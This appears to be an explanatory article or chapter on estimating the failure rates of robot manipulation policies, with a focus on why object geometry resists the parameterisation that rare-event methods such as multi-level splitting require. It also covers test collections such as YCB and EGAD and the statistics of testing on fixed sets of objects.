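# Evaluating robustness to object geometry and other factors that have no natural parameters

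## How is robustness measured when the environment can be described by numbers?

Robustness evaluation tests a system under conditions that differ from the ones in which it normally works. In robotics and self-driving, the system is usually a policy, which is a program that turns a machine's observations into actions. Policies are now mostly trained neural networks. For example, the policy for a robot arm that picks up mugs from a table and stands them on a shelf receives camera images and sends motor commands. A rollout is one attempt at the task, from the first image until the mug is on the shelf or the floor.

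Rollouts on a real arm are slow and sometimes expensive. In *Representing Unstructured Environments for Robotic Manipulation*, Gao (2021) built an arm that shelves mugs and hangs them on a rack by their handles. The gripper finger broke twice during development despite a lot of safety monitoring. So most large-scale testing happens in a simulator, a program that computes the physics of the arm and mug and renders the images the camera would take.

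A simulator needs the mug's shape as data. Usually that is a mesh, a surface made of points (vertices) joined into triangles. A voxel grid instead divides space into small cubes and marks each one full or empty. A learned shape model represents the mug more compactly, as a short code of numbers that a neural network expands into the whole shape. The space of all such codes is the model's latent space.

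Much of the rest of the scene is easier to describe with numbers. The camera's position and orientation take six numbers, the mug's take another six, and friction takes one. Features that can be specified by a few continuous numbers are called parameterised factors, and changing them can greatly reduce a policy's success. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) leaves a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks unchanged and alters only the robot's rig, including its camera placement, calibration and timing. Nine vision-language-action models (policies that take images plus a written instruction) succeed on 93 to 98 percent of the standard episodes. For the eight that ran on every task suite, pooled success drops to 77 percent at middle severity and 51 percent at the highest, with camera placement causing the most harm. Standard scores also don't show which policy will hold up best when conditions change.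 In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which perturbs the same kind of model in a wider range of ways, the policy CogACT trails AVA-VLA by one point in clean conditions (94 against 95 percent) but leads it by almost nine under perturbation.

### Risk, failure search and failure rate

Gao represents everything that varies as one list of numbers x. For the mug arm, x includes the camera's position and tilt, the mug's place on the table, its weight, and the friction of its glaze. A risk function r(x) gives each list a score, which is higher when the system is closer to failing. A natural score for the mug arm is the distance between where the mug ends up and where it belongs, with some very large value if the arm drops it. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a test suite for industrial pick-and-place, counts a stable placement within 3 cm of the target as a success, so we set the threshold r\* to 3 cm.

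Two problems follow from this:

- Failure search: find conditions x₁, …, xₖ with r(xᵢ) ≥ r\*.
- Failure rate: compute p = P(r(X) ≥ r\*), where X is a random condition drawn from a stated prior distribution.

*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, uses the terms falsification and failure probability estimation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), adds a task between these two, finding the most likely failure.

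An engineer can add the failing conditions to the training set and retrain the policy. Someone deciding whether to deploy it wants the failure rate p, because in an open environment such as city traffic it is trivial to show that some failure exists, as Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. But the rate depends on the prior as well as the policy. Giving wet, slippery mugs more weight in the prior will probably raise p even if the policy stays the same.

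### Why not prove that no failure exists?

A proof that r(x) stays below r\* everywhere would be stronger evidence than any estimate. Formal verification seeks such a proof, typically by computing bounds on a network's possible outputs over a whole region of inputs. This is difficult for large networks, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. One of the competition's benchmarks uses vision transformers, image networks built on the attention mechanism that most large models now share. Its proposers had to limit them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the task was only to prove that the label of a small image stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range.

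That is one decision about one image, whereas a rollout chains many decisions, each of which changes the next camera image. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verify rollouts of a car that has to brake before an obstacle. The car's state consists of two numbers, distance and speed, and the camera image is 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers divided the possible starting states into 10,000 cells, proved 6,536 safe and found a failing run in each of the other 3,464. No cell remained undecided, an advance over the previous best method, which had left 38 percent undecided. The computation took 1,043 GPU-hours.

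On a colour version of the problem, 120 cells could be verified within about 10 GPU-hours for a small convolutional perception network, and 10 cells for an attention network with 1.73 million parameters. One of the robot policies in Kim's tests has three billion parameters. The guarantee also covers only a surrogate system, in which a small image-generating network replaces the camera, and no theorem connects the surrogate to the system with the camera.

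A proof also holds only inside the region it covers. Sinha and colleagues tested a controller for MountainCar, a toy problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The controller had been formally verified for a range of starting positions with the car at rest. When they added a tiny random starting velocity, it failed 1.6 times in 100,000. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) concluded in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the failure rate is below an acceptable level.

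### What naive sampling costs

The obvious way to estimate a failure rate, called naive Monte Carlo, is to draw N conditions x from the prior, run one rollout in each, and compute the fraction that fail. The estimate is unbiased, the rollouts can run in parallel, and the method works the same way however many numbers x contains.

Random sampling needs many samples to estimate the failure rate p when failures are rare. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* that one sample has a relative error (standard deviation divided by mean) of √((1−p)/p), so the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy grows roughly as 1/p. With N samples, the relative error is √((1−p)/(pN)). At a failure rate of one in a million, 100 million rollouts yield about 100 failures, which fix p only to within about 10 percent.

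In Kim's simulations, a rollout took between 1 and 15 seconds, and a campaign of 30,000 took just under 14 hours on one GPU. At that rate, running 100 million rollouts to test one version of one policy would take more than five years, or about three weeks on a hundred GPUs. A campaign of 30,000 rollouts would have a 97% chance of finding no failures.

Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a thousand robot arms that each handle a thousand mugs a day would have about one failure a day between them.

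Current general-purpose policies are far from that standard. *E0.5* (2026) describes a policy that succeeds on 8,905 of 10,030 perturbed tasks in LIBERO-Plus, another variant of the same task family. That is a failure rate of about 11 percent, which is high enough to measure well by counting failures. On a synthetic test problem, Sinha and colleagues found that more sophisticated methods were worth their overhead only at failure rates below about one in a thousand. Those methods suit systems that already work well, or narrow ones.

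### Multi-level splitting

Multi-level splitting goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 on the transmission of particles. The idea is to replace one very rare event by a chain of fairly common ones. Choose rising risk levels −∞ = r₀ < r₁ < … < rₖ = r\*. A condition that reaches the top level has passed all the lower ones, so the failure rate factors into conditional probabilities:

p = P(r(X) ≥ r₁) × P(r(X) ≥ r₂ | r(X) ≥ r₁) × … × P(r(X) ≥ rₖ | r(X) ≥ rₖ₋₁)

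With six levels and a factor of 0.1 at each, p is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, but the event at each stage has a probability of one in ten.

Suppose we draw 1,000 conditions for the mug arm from the prior and run them. In 100 of them, the mug lands at least 0.6 cm from its target, so r₁ is 0.6 cm and the first factor is 0.1. We discard the other 900 conditions and copy the remaining 100 at random until there are 1,000 again. We then perturb the copies so that they spread over the whole region where the error is at least 0.6 cm. If 100 of these new conditions give an error of 1.1 cm or more, the second threshold is 1.1 cm and the second factor is also 0.1. By the sixth level, the threshold has reached 3 cm and the conditions that meet it are failures, so the procedure also serves as a failure search.

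The shaking apart is the delicate step. It has to produce samples from the prior restricted to conditions with r(x) ≥ rᵢ, and nobody has a formula for that region. Markov chain Monte Carlo gets around this with a random walk:

1. Start from a surviving condition x.
2. Propose a neighbour x′ by adding Gaussian noise to x. The camera tilts by a fraction of a degree, the mug slides a few millimetres, the friction changes slightly.
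3. Run a rollout at x′. If r(x′) is below the current level, stay at x.
4. Otherwise move to x′ with probability min(1, p(x′)/p(x)), where p(·) is the prior density.
5. Repeat from wherever the walk now stands.

Step 4 makes the time the walk spends in each region proportional to that region's prior probability. The general Metropolis-Hastings rule also corrects for asymmetric proposals, but a Gaussian centred on the current point is symmetric, so the correction cancels. After enough steps, the walk's position no longer depends on its starting point and is a fair sample from the restricted prior.

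Every proposal requires a rollout. With N conditions and T steps of the walk between levels, six levels take N(1 + 5T) rollouts, or 101,000 for N = 1,000 and T = 20. If the walks end up independent of their starting points, each factor has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N. The six together have a relative variance of about 54/N, which gives an error of 23 percent for N = 1,000. Matching the 10 percent error of naive sampling takes N = 5,400 and about 545,000 rollouts. At Kim's pace, that is ten or eleven days, compared with five years for naive sampling.

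However, twenty steps is an optimistic guess. Webb and colleagues, who brought the method to neural networks, used 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps. Six levels at those settings require about 50 million evaluations, half of what naive sampling needs to estimate a probability of one in a million. This was practical because their network was tiny and a typical run took three seconds. When every step requires a physics simulation, the saving depends on how few steps are enough.

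The levels must also be chosen carefully. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) distinguishes fixed-level splitting, in which the tester sets the levels beforehand, from adaptive splitting, which sets them using the samples. Fixed levels can be so far apart that no sample reaches the next one and the run cannot continue. Adaptive splitting, which *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) also lists under the name subset simulation, sets each new level at a quantile of the current risks, for instance so that the top tenth survives. If the system cannot fail, however, the levels keep rising indefinitely. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum and return zero. This zero is a statistical judgement that failures are rarer than the minimum, and does not prove that they are impossible.

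All of this requires a graded score. If r(x) records only success or failure, there are no intermediate values to guide a search.

### How well it works

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a network that judges whether two cars will collide. The network is small enough for formal proof to show which properties can be violated, and 172 of the 500 can. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172. Naive Monte Carlo found none for the eight properties with the rarest violations, even with ten billion samples per property.

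Sinha and colleagues ran a harder comparison, giving naive sampling and adaptive splitting the same number of simulator runs. The table shows relative mean-square errors over ten trials, except for the two racing policies, where it shows only the variance part of that error. Always estimating zero would give an error of 1.

| Problem | Numbers in x | True failure rate | Naive error | Splitting error |
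|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic function | 2 | 3.6 in a million | 1.18 | 0.02 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 16 in a million | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 100 | 23 in a million | 1.10 | 0.03 |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 100 | 240 in a million | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Car racing, policy 1 | 24 | about 25 in a million | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Car racing, policy 2 | 24 | about 9.5 in a million | 0.95 | 0.82 |

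Splitting works very well with 100 numbers describing gusts of wind but worse than plain counting with the two numbers describing a toy car in MountainCar, so the number of dimensions is evidently not the obstacle. In MountainCar the failing conditions form a thin, sharply curved region, and a Gaussian step from inside it nearly always lands outside. The walks therefore hardly move, the copied samples stay nearly identical, and the estimate is less accurate. Sinha and colleagues' own method follows the gradient of the risk and learns a transformation that straightens the space. It reduces the MountainCar error to 0.09, but it needs a simulator that supplies gradients or a second model to approximate them.

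Importance sampling draws conditions from a distribution that makes failures more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used an adaptive version on a complete driving system in highway traffic and needed 2 to 20 times less effort than naive sampling. A typical risk of the method, which Bai and colleagues explain, is that the new distribution overlooks a second region of failures. A stray sample from that region then gets a very large weight and badly distorts the estimate.

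### What the search needs from its space

Splitting with a Gaussian walk assumes three things besides a simulator. First, adding a little noise to a test condition must produce another valid test condition. Second, the space of conditions must have a prior that can be sampled to start the method and whose density can be compared at two points. Third, the space must have locality, meaning that similar conditions carry similar risk. Locality makes the method efficient because camera angles close to one that nearly makes the arm miss are good candidates for causing a miss. Gao notes that the method reduces to naive Monte Carlo if proposals are drawn uniformly from the whole space, regardless of the current point.

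Camera angle, friction and weight meet all three demands. Kim's test suite varies eight factors, most of them numerical, such as friction from 0.05 to 1.2 and mass from 50 grams to 2 kilograms. Another of the eight is the object's geometry, which takes four values: box, cylinder, sphere and irregular. There is no small step from "cylinder" to "irregular", and the list gives no coordinates for a mug with a handle. A search over mugs therefore needs another way to define neighbours, such as the graph Gao built over a collection of real examples.

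## Why can object geometry not be described in the same way?

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether the mug arm can handle any mug a customer might own. Gao describes a similar goal for a kitchen-cleaning robot, which should be safe in "all possible kitchens", or at least very unlikely to fail in "a usual kitchen". If the kitchen contains a single known object, both phrases have an exact meaning. "All possible kitchens" is the set of positions and orientations the object can take, and "a usual kitchen" is a probability distribution over that set, such as a uniform one within certain bounds. If the objects differ in shape, both phrases are harder to define mathematically. Gao found it surprisingly hard to define a parametric model (a formula with a fixed list of adjustable numbers) that captures "all possible mugs". Without such a model, multi-level splitting and similar methods have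 no continuous space to search.

That was in 2021. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), which proposes a way to search over deformations of a known object, reported that there was still no formal framework for testing robot policies under plausible changes of shape.

A mesh or voxel grid does describe any particular mug in numbers. The hard part is finding numbers that a test can vary.

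### Pose

The six numbers for a mug's position and orientation, together called its pose, don't distinguish an espresso cup from a beer tankard.

Searching over pose alone leaves out a lot, as an early study shows. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues tested image classifiers on rendered pictures of 30 objects from traffic scenes, such as a school bus. For each object, they varied only the pose and kept the mesh, texture images, background, camera and lighting fixed. For the median object, the classifier gave the right label in about 3 percent of random poses. Even after they added failing poses of the 30 objects to the training data, the retrained network did not generalise well to other objects of the same class.

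Pose has the same limitation when it is used to instruct a robot. When Gao takes the pose in which a reference mug hangs correctly on a rack and applies it to a smaller mug, the smaller mug's handle misses the rack completely. A larger mug ends up partly inside the table when it is given the pose in which the reference mug stands on the table. On a real arm, a pose-based system failed in 10 of 25 attempts to wipe a whiteboard with erasers of various shapes and sizes. Gao's system, which doesn't use pose, failed in 1 of 25.

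### Keypoints

Gao's system instead uses keypoints, a few spots that every object of a kind has. To stand a mug upright, it locates the centres of the bottom and the top, then computes the movement that puts the bottom on its target and makes the line between them vertical. This works for very different mugs because the system uses no other information about them.

Gao initially planned to use keypoints for testing as well. They would work for a box, since its eight corners fix the whole shape. But two mugs with identical keypoints can differ in the thickness of their walls or the curve of their handles, and the gripper has to close on those parts. Gao's grasp planner takes detailed depth data from the camera because keypoints alone generally aren't enough to determine a good grasp. A search over keypoint positions would therefore miss failures caused by the rest of the mug's shape.

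### Templates

With a template, the tester starts from one complete mug surface and describes other mugs as bent and stretched versions of it. Gao illustrates the difficulty with this approach by fitting a shoe template to a scan of a boot. One fitting program, which could move, turn and scale the shoe, gave different results with different random seeds, and none matched the boot. A second program could also bend the shoe freely, but still could not reproduce the boot.

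Better fitting software might do well on boots, but stretching and bending a shape cannot add or remove a handle, because they never change the number of holes. A mug with one handle has one hole through it, like a doughnut. A beaker has none, and a soup cup with two handles has two. The number of holes is part of what mathematicians call a shape's topology. Bauer, Bruveris and Michor (2013), in *Overview of the Geometries of Shape Spaces and Diffeomorphism Groups*, survey the mathematics of spaces whose points are whole shapes. They fix one model surface and admit only shapes with the same topology, so beakers, mugs and soup cups belong to three separate spaces, with no path between them.

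An engineer could get around this by programming a family of mugs, with numbers for the height, radius, wall thickness and handle, plus a switch for how many handles there are. Splitting could search this family and might well find that the arm fails when the handle is too tight for its finger. But the family contains only the variation its author thought of. A square mug, a mug with a chipped rim and one shaped like a cat's head would all need new numbers. Bauer and colleagues describe the space of shapes as infinite-dimensional, which means that no finite list of numbers covers all of it. A failure rate computed over the programmed family holds only for mugs in that family.

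### Voxel grids

A voxel grid can represent a mug with any number of handles. A cube 12 cm wide, divided into 32 × 32 × 32 cells each a little under 4 mm across, can represent any ordinary mug at that resolution, and a finer grid captures finer detail. Each of the 32,768 cells is either filled or empty, so the grid has 2 to the power 32,768 possible settings, a number with 9,865 digits.

Almost none of these settings is a mug. If a coin toss decides whether each cell is full, about half the cells are full (16,384, give or take about 90), whereas the clay of an ordinary mug fills only about a tenth of the cube. Practically every random object from this grid therefore looks like a block of sponge. Gao comments that we should not expect the robot to handle such objects, so a tester learns nothing from its failures on them.

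Starting from a real mug and taking small steps doesn't solve the problem. Changing one cell usually adds a crumb of material in mid-air beside the mug, or makes a dent or pinhole in its wall. After a few hundred changes, the mug is surrounded by crumbs. Splitting would even favour such shapes, because they make the mug hard to pick up. The method lacks a prior over the voxel space that gives realistic objects a high probability and sponge-like shapes almost none.

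### Distance between shapes

A voxel grid gives a shape coordinates, but they are nearly useless for testing. A failure search relies on locality, which also requires a distance between shapes.

Comparing two meshes vertex by vertex is a poor way to measure how their shapes differ, because one object can have many meshes. The meshes in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment have 9,908 triangles on average, and renumbering the vertices of one changes its list of coordinates but not the object. Bauer and colleagues deal with this by treating all the ways of laying coordinates over a surface as the same shape.

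Mathematicians measure the distance between shapes by deformation, so that two mugs are close if a small deformation turns one into the other. They assign a size to each tiny deformation, add up the sizes along a path from one shape to the other, and look for the path with the smallest total. The simplest measure of size squares the speed at which each point moves perpendicular to the surface and adds up the result over the whole surface. Michor and Mumford proved in *Vanishing geodesic distance on spaces of submanifolds and diffeomorphisms* that this measure makes the distance between any two shapes zero. Harms (2010) recounts the surprise at this result in *Sobolev metrics on shape space of surfaces*.

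Fine ridges show how this can happen. Suppose a flat patch has to rise at speed v. If the patch first breaks up into ridges with slope s, its area grows by a factor of √(1+s²), but the speed perpendicular to the surface drops to v/√(1+s²). The cost per unit of original area is the perpendicular speed squared times the growth in area:

v²/(1+s²) × √(1+s²) = v²/√(1+s²)

This approaches zero as the ridges become steeper. By this measure, the distance between an espresso cup with one handle and a beer tankard with one handle is zero.

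Harms repairs the distance by adding a penalty for differences in movement between neighbouring points, which penalises ridges, and proves that distances no longer vanish if this penalty is strong enough. But a distance should pick out the salient features of a shape, and Harms notes that what counts as salient depends on the application. For the mug arm, the salient features are those that determine whether the mug reaches the shelf. If the arm lifts mugs by putting a finger through the handle, it fails when the opening is 1 mm too narrow for the finger and succeeds when the opening is just 2 mm wider. An embossed pattern changes the mug's whole surface but may not affect the grasp. *Geometric Red-Teaming* reports small, realistic deformations that cause failure in policies that succeed on the original object. So a distance can be mathematically sound and still lack locality, and only rollouts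 can show whether similar shapes carry similar risk for a given policy.

### How the choice of coordinates changes the failure rate

A failure rate also requires a probability distribution over shapes. This is difficult even when shape comes down to a single number. Suppose all cups are scaled copies of one design, with a radius between 3 and 5 cm, and the robot fails whenever the radius exceeds 4.5 cm because its gripper can't open any wider. A tester who doesn't know which sizes are common might decide to treat them all as equally likely. The result depends on how the tester measures size:

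| Quantity with a uniform distribution | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | (5 − 4.5) / (5 − 3) | 25% |
| Cross-section area | (5² − 4.5²) / (5² − 3²) | about 30% |
| Volume, at fixed proportions | (5³ − 4.5³) / (5³ − 3³) | about 35% |

The robot is the same in every row, and so is the range of cups.

Philosophers know this problem as one of Bertrand's paradoxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a version from van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if side length is uniformly distributed, 1/4 if face area is, and 1/8 if volume is. The physicist E. T. Jaynes replied that equivalent descriptions of a problem should receive the same probabilities, and that this requirement sometimes singles out one distribution. For the cups, a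 uniform distribution over the logarithm of the radius would meet this requirement, because it is also uniform over the logarithms of area and volume. The failure rate is then about 21 percent whichever quantity the tester uses, but this agreement is not evidence that potters make cups in those proportions.

The choice of scale also affects results in actual tests. Kim samples friction uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.05 to 1.2. For the Franka Panda, an arm with a two-fingered gripper, the success rate rises above 50 percent at a friction of about 0.49. On the logarithmic scale, 72 percent of the samples fall below that value, compared with 38 percent on an ordinary scale. The arm succeeded in 33 percent of its first 10,000 rollouts and would have done better if Kim had sampled friction on the ordinary scale.

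Realistic ranges for each number don't guarantee realistic combinations either. Kim varies mass and size independently and lists this as a limitation, since larger objects tend to be heavier. The ranges allow a 2 cm cube that weighs 2 kg, which would be about 13 times as dense as gold.

When a factor is a single number, the tester can choose its distribution by measuring the cups that customers own. This is much harder for whole shapes. Bauer and colleagues point out that the space of shapes is non-linear, which makes statistics difficult. For instance, averaging the voxel grids of two mugs, one with its handle on the left and the other on the right, gives a mug with two half-solid handles. The tester can't default to a uniform distribution either. In an infinite-dimensional vector space, any measure of volume that stays the same when a region shifts must give every open region a volume of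 zero or infinity.

### Geometry as a label

Many robustness benchmarks avoid the problem by not varying shape. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applies 19 perturbations to simulated tasks with objects such as cubes, dishes and a banana. These change the objects' colour, texture, size and starting pose, as well as the lighting, the camera and the wording of the instructions, but none changes an object's shape. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), "object variation" means colour, texture and scale. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) has seven kinds of perturbation, from camera viewpoint to sensor noise. *LIBERO-MOR* has 22, but only two act on the simulated environment itself, one by changing how objects move and the other by adding a distracting object.

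Kim's test suite describes geometry with four labels (box, cylinder, sphere and irregular) and a number that scales the object to between 2 and 12 cm. The labels are equally likely, so a quarter of the objects are spheres, probably a far larger share than in most warehouses.

Labels like these can reveal large differences between broad kinds of object. If the labels are evenly spread over the 20,000 rollouts with the Franka Panda, each has about 5,000, enough to detect a difference of roughly three percentage points in success rate between two labels. Kim fitted a model that predicts failure from the test conditions, with a single term for shape. The shape coefficient was 0.009, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with −0.956 for friction and −0.134 for size. This is hard to reconcile with Kim's statement elsewhere in the paper that shape is among the strongest predictors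 of failure for this gripper.

The near-zero coefficient is weak evidence that shape doesn't matter, because each rollout's record describes the object's shape with only one of the four words. If 2 percent of the irregular objects had a thin handle and the arm dropped all of those, the success rate for irregular objects would fall by two points at most, and nothing in the data would connect the failures with handles.

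The labels don't help a search find such objects either. Kim's second round of sampling concentrates on the ranges of friction, mass and other continuous factors in which the arm succeeds 30 to 70 percent of the time. It cannot narrow geometry in this way because labels have no range.

Kim dropped shape and size for a second arm, the UR5e with a suction gripper, arguing that suction is insensitive to shape. That is true by construction in the simulator, where the gripper forms a rigid joint with any object it touches. But Kim acknowledges elsewhere that suction grippers can handle a smaller range of object geometries. The UR5e's 74 percent success rate therefore doesn't measure how well it handles objects that a suction cup can't seal against.

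### Texture, clothing and clutter

A simulator stores an object's texture as an image that wraps around the mesh. Random pixels produce a texture like television static, much as random voxels produce a shape like a sponge. A shop could print static on a real mug, but some voxel grids describe objects that nobody could make, such as a mug with crumbs hovering beside it. Since almost any texture is physically possible, the main problem is the lack of a distribution that separates common textures from rare ones. Kim again uses a short list, this time of five materials for the table.

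Gao's example from self-driving is "all possible human clothing". A coat has a shape and a texture, and its shape changes even within one rollout because its folds move with every step the wearer takes. Clutter is also hard to describe because the number of parameters depends on the number of obstacles. Five obstacles need thirty numbers for their poses alone, while an empty table needs none. Kim's list of test conditions describes clutter only by the number of obstacles, from zero to five.

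For factors like these, Gao collects real examples instead of describing the whole range. Every object in the collection is realistic, but a search cannot use the risk of one object to predict the risk of another.

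## What can a fixed collection of test objects show?

The simplest way to use a collection is to run the policy on every object in it and count the failures. The share of failures is the failure rate under the empirical distribution that gives each object equal weight. A manufacturer who buys 50 mugs and tries the robot arm on all of them gets a failure rate without describing the space of mugs. How well that rate holds for customers' mugs depends on how the manufacturer chose the 50 and whether 50 is enough.

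### The YCB set

The best-known collection in robot manipulation is the Yale-CMU-Berkeley (YCB) set. Calli, Walsman and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking in Manipulation Research*, list 73 entries, including a cracker box, a plastic banana, a power drill and a length of chain. They started from objects often used in earlier research, and looked for variety in shape, size, texture, transparency and stiffness. The set also had to fit in a large suitcase, weigh under 22 kg and cost about $350. They avoided anything fragile or perishable, and products that shops might soon stop selling. The objects come with meshes built from scans, so a lab can run the same test in a simulator.

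These criteria are sensible for the YCB set's purpose, which was to let labs compare their robots on the same objects, but they produce a poor sample of what people own. The set's only coffee mug is enamelled metal and its wine glass is plastic, presumably because ceramic and glass would break. Success with this mug doesn't show that a robot can handle other mugs.

Researchers were slow to adopt the YCB set. *EGAD! an Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset* (Morrison, Corke and Leitner, 2020) surveyed 22 papers from 2015 to 2019 on choosing grasps from camera images. Four used YCB objects, while 17 used household objects that the researchers had picked themselves and that nobody else could reproduce.

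YCB objects appear in several evaluations from 2025 and 2026. *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) tests grasping on ten of them, with five starting poses each. Five of the ten come from DexYCB, a dataset of people handling YCB objects, and two rival methods struggled with the other five. The grasping test in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* uses 22 YCB models, all of which the policy could already grasp at least 25 percent of the time. That filter suits a search for deformations that break a working policy, but a failure rate over those 22 would leave out the objects the policy handles worst.

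Labs can use the same objects and still run different tests. Chen, Kimble and colleagues (2026) point out in *ManipulationNet* that readers of a paper can't check whether a lab followed the protocol. In their benchmark, labs receive standard kits, and a person validates the results centrally. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) divides current physical benchmarks into those with standard hardware, such as YCB, and those with designs that any lab can print, such as miniature furniture for assembly.

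### Evolving a set of shapes

EGAD is a set of 3D-printable objects. Morrison et al. generated the shapes with an evolutionary search designed to spread them evenly over shape complexity and grasp difficulty.

Complexity depends on how the surface bends at each vertex of the mesh. On a flat surface, the corners of the triangles that meet at a vertex add up to 2π, or 360 degrees. At the corner of a cube they add up to only 270 degrees, so the vertex has an angular deficit of 90 degrees. Morrison and colleagues sort the deficits of all vertices into narrow bins and compute the entropy

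H = −Σ p(b) log p(b)

where p(b) is the share of vertices in bin b. A finely meshed cube scores low, because nearly all its vertices lie on faces or edges and have a deficit of zero. A crumpled lump has vertices with many different deficits and scores high.

To rate grasp difficulty, a planning program samples 100 grasps in which two fingers press on the object from opposite sides. It scores how well each grasp would withstand disturbances. The object's rating is the 75th percentile of those scores, so an object counts as difficult if even its better grasps are weak.

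Each shape comes from a small neural network that takes the coordinates of a point and outputs a number. Wherever the number exceeds a threshold, the voxel is full. Neighbouring points usually get similar outputs, so the result is a solid lump, unlike the sponge that random voxels produce. The program then keeps the largest connected piece, converts it to a smooth mesh and removes details too small to print. The search works on a grid of 25 by 25 cells, one axis for each measure, with room for four objects per cell:

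1. Generate 100 random networks and put their shapes in the matching cells.
2. Draw 100 networks from the grid at random. Add or remove connections, change weights, or combine two networks into one.
3. Build the new shapes, measure them and put them in their cells.
4. If a cell holds more than four objects, discard the one that most resembles its ten closest matches in the whole collection.
5. Go back to step 2, for 2,000 rounds in all.

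The search tried about 200,000 shapes and kept 2,331, which fill 93 percent of the 2,500 places. Most of the gaps are at the extremes, since very simple shapes are rarely hard to grasp. Dex-Net 2.0, a widely used collection of 1,497 object models, fills 37 percent, and many of its complex objects are similar aircraft and chairs. YCB fills only 3 percent because it is small; its 78 scanned models could fill at most 3.1 percent. The average YCB model is as different from its closest matches as the average EGAD shape is from its own.

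For tests on real robots, the researchers selected 49 shapes, one for each cell of a coarser 7 by 7 grid. Each lab prints them at a scale that suits its gripper, because the same shape can be easy to grasp at one size and hard at another. In the first test, a Franka Panda arm using GG-CNN, a grasp-detection network of the time, tried to grasp each object 20 times. It succeeded in 58 percent of the 980 attempts overall, with rates of 69 percent for the seven easiest objects and 40 percent for the seven hardest.

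Some objects did not fit this trend. The robot failed on two fairly easy objects far more often than on their neighbours on the grid, because the network chose grasps that were too shallow. It did better on an object with a bumpy surface than the object's rating suggested, because the gripper's silicone fingertips moulded around the bumps. A single average over a bag of household objects would have hidden both effects.

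The 58 percent gives equal weight to every combination of complexity and difficulty, so it is not a failure rate for any kitchen or warehouse. A tester could reweight the combinations by measuring customers' objects and counting how many fall into each. But one evolved object would then have to represent every real object of similar complexity and difficulty, and the exceptions in the first test show how unreliable that is.

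### Counting objects instead of rollouts

Suppose the manufacturer instead draws 49 mugs at random from customers' kitchens, and the arm handles them all. If the arm would always fail on a fraction q of all mugs, the probability of drawing 49 mugs it can handle is (1 − q)⁴⁹, which falls to 5 percent at q = 0.059. So a perfect result on 49 random mugs shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the arm fails on at most about 6 percent of all mugs. With ten mugs the limit is 26 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes 299 mugs, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes almost 3,000.

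The calculation is valid only if the tester draws the mugs at random and doesn't choose later ones based on earlier failures. It therefore doesn't apply to the 49 EGAD objects, which an algorithm chose to differ from one another.

More rollouts with the same mugs don't lower these limits. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, derive a formula for randomly generated scenes that works equally well for objects. If a robot tries K random objects J times each, the variance of its average success rate is

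(σ² + B/J) / K

Here σ² is the variance of the true success rate across objects. B measures the chance variation in a single rollout and is the average of p(1 − p) over the objects, where p is an object's success rate. Increasing J shrinks only the second term, so the variance never drops below σ²/K, however often the robot repeats the test.

Suppose the arm always succeeds with half of all mugs and succeeds 60 percent of the time with the other half. The average is 80 percent. Each mug's success rate is 20 points from the average, so σ² = 0.2² = 0.04, and B is half of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.12. A budget of 1,000 rollouts then gives very different precision depending on the number of mugs:

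| Mugs | Rollouts per mug | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 6.4 points |
| 50 | 20 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points |

Treating 1,000 rollouts with ten mugs as 1,000 independent trials gives the standard error of 1.3 points in the last row, but the true one is five times as large. One rollout with each of 39 different mugs would be as precise as the 1,000 rollouts with ten.

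A small fixed set works much better for comparing two robots. If each robot is tested on its own ten random mugs, with 100 rollouts per mug, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of 9.1 points. If both are tested on the same ten, the difficulty of the mugs cancels out and the standard error falls to 1.5 points. This assumes that a hard mug lowers both success rates equally, which is doubtful for, say, a suction cup and a two-fingered gripper, because they have trouble with different shapes.

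Developers can also tune a robot to a set they know in advance. To limit this, Gläßer and colleagues generate the test at the last moment. Their program randomly arranges doors, drawers and open compartments in an IKEA shelf, and for search tasks it also draws from 79 YCB objects. Any lab can rebuild the same scene from its seed number. The arrangements are new to the robot, but a developer can still buy all 79 objects and practise with them.

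### Guarantees for new objects

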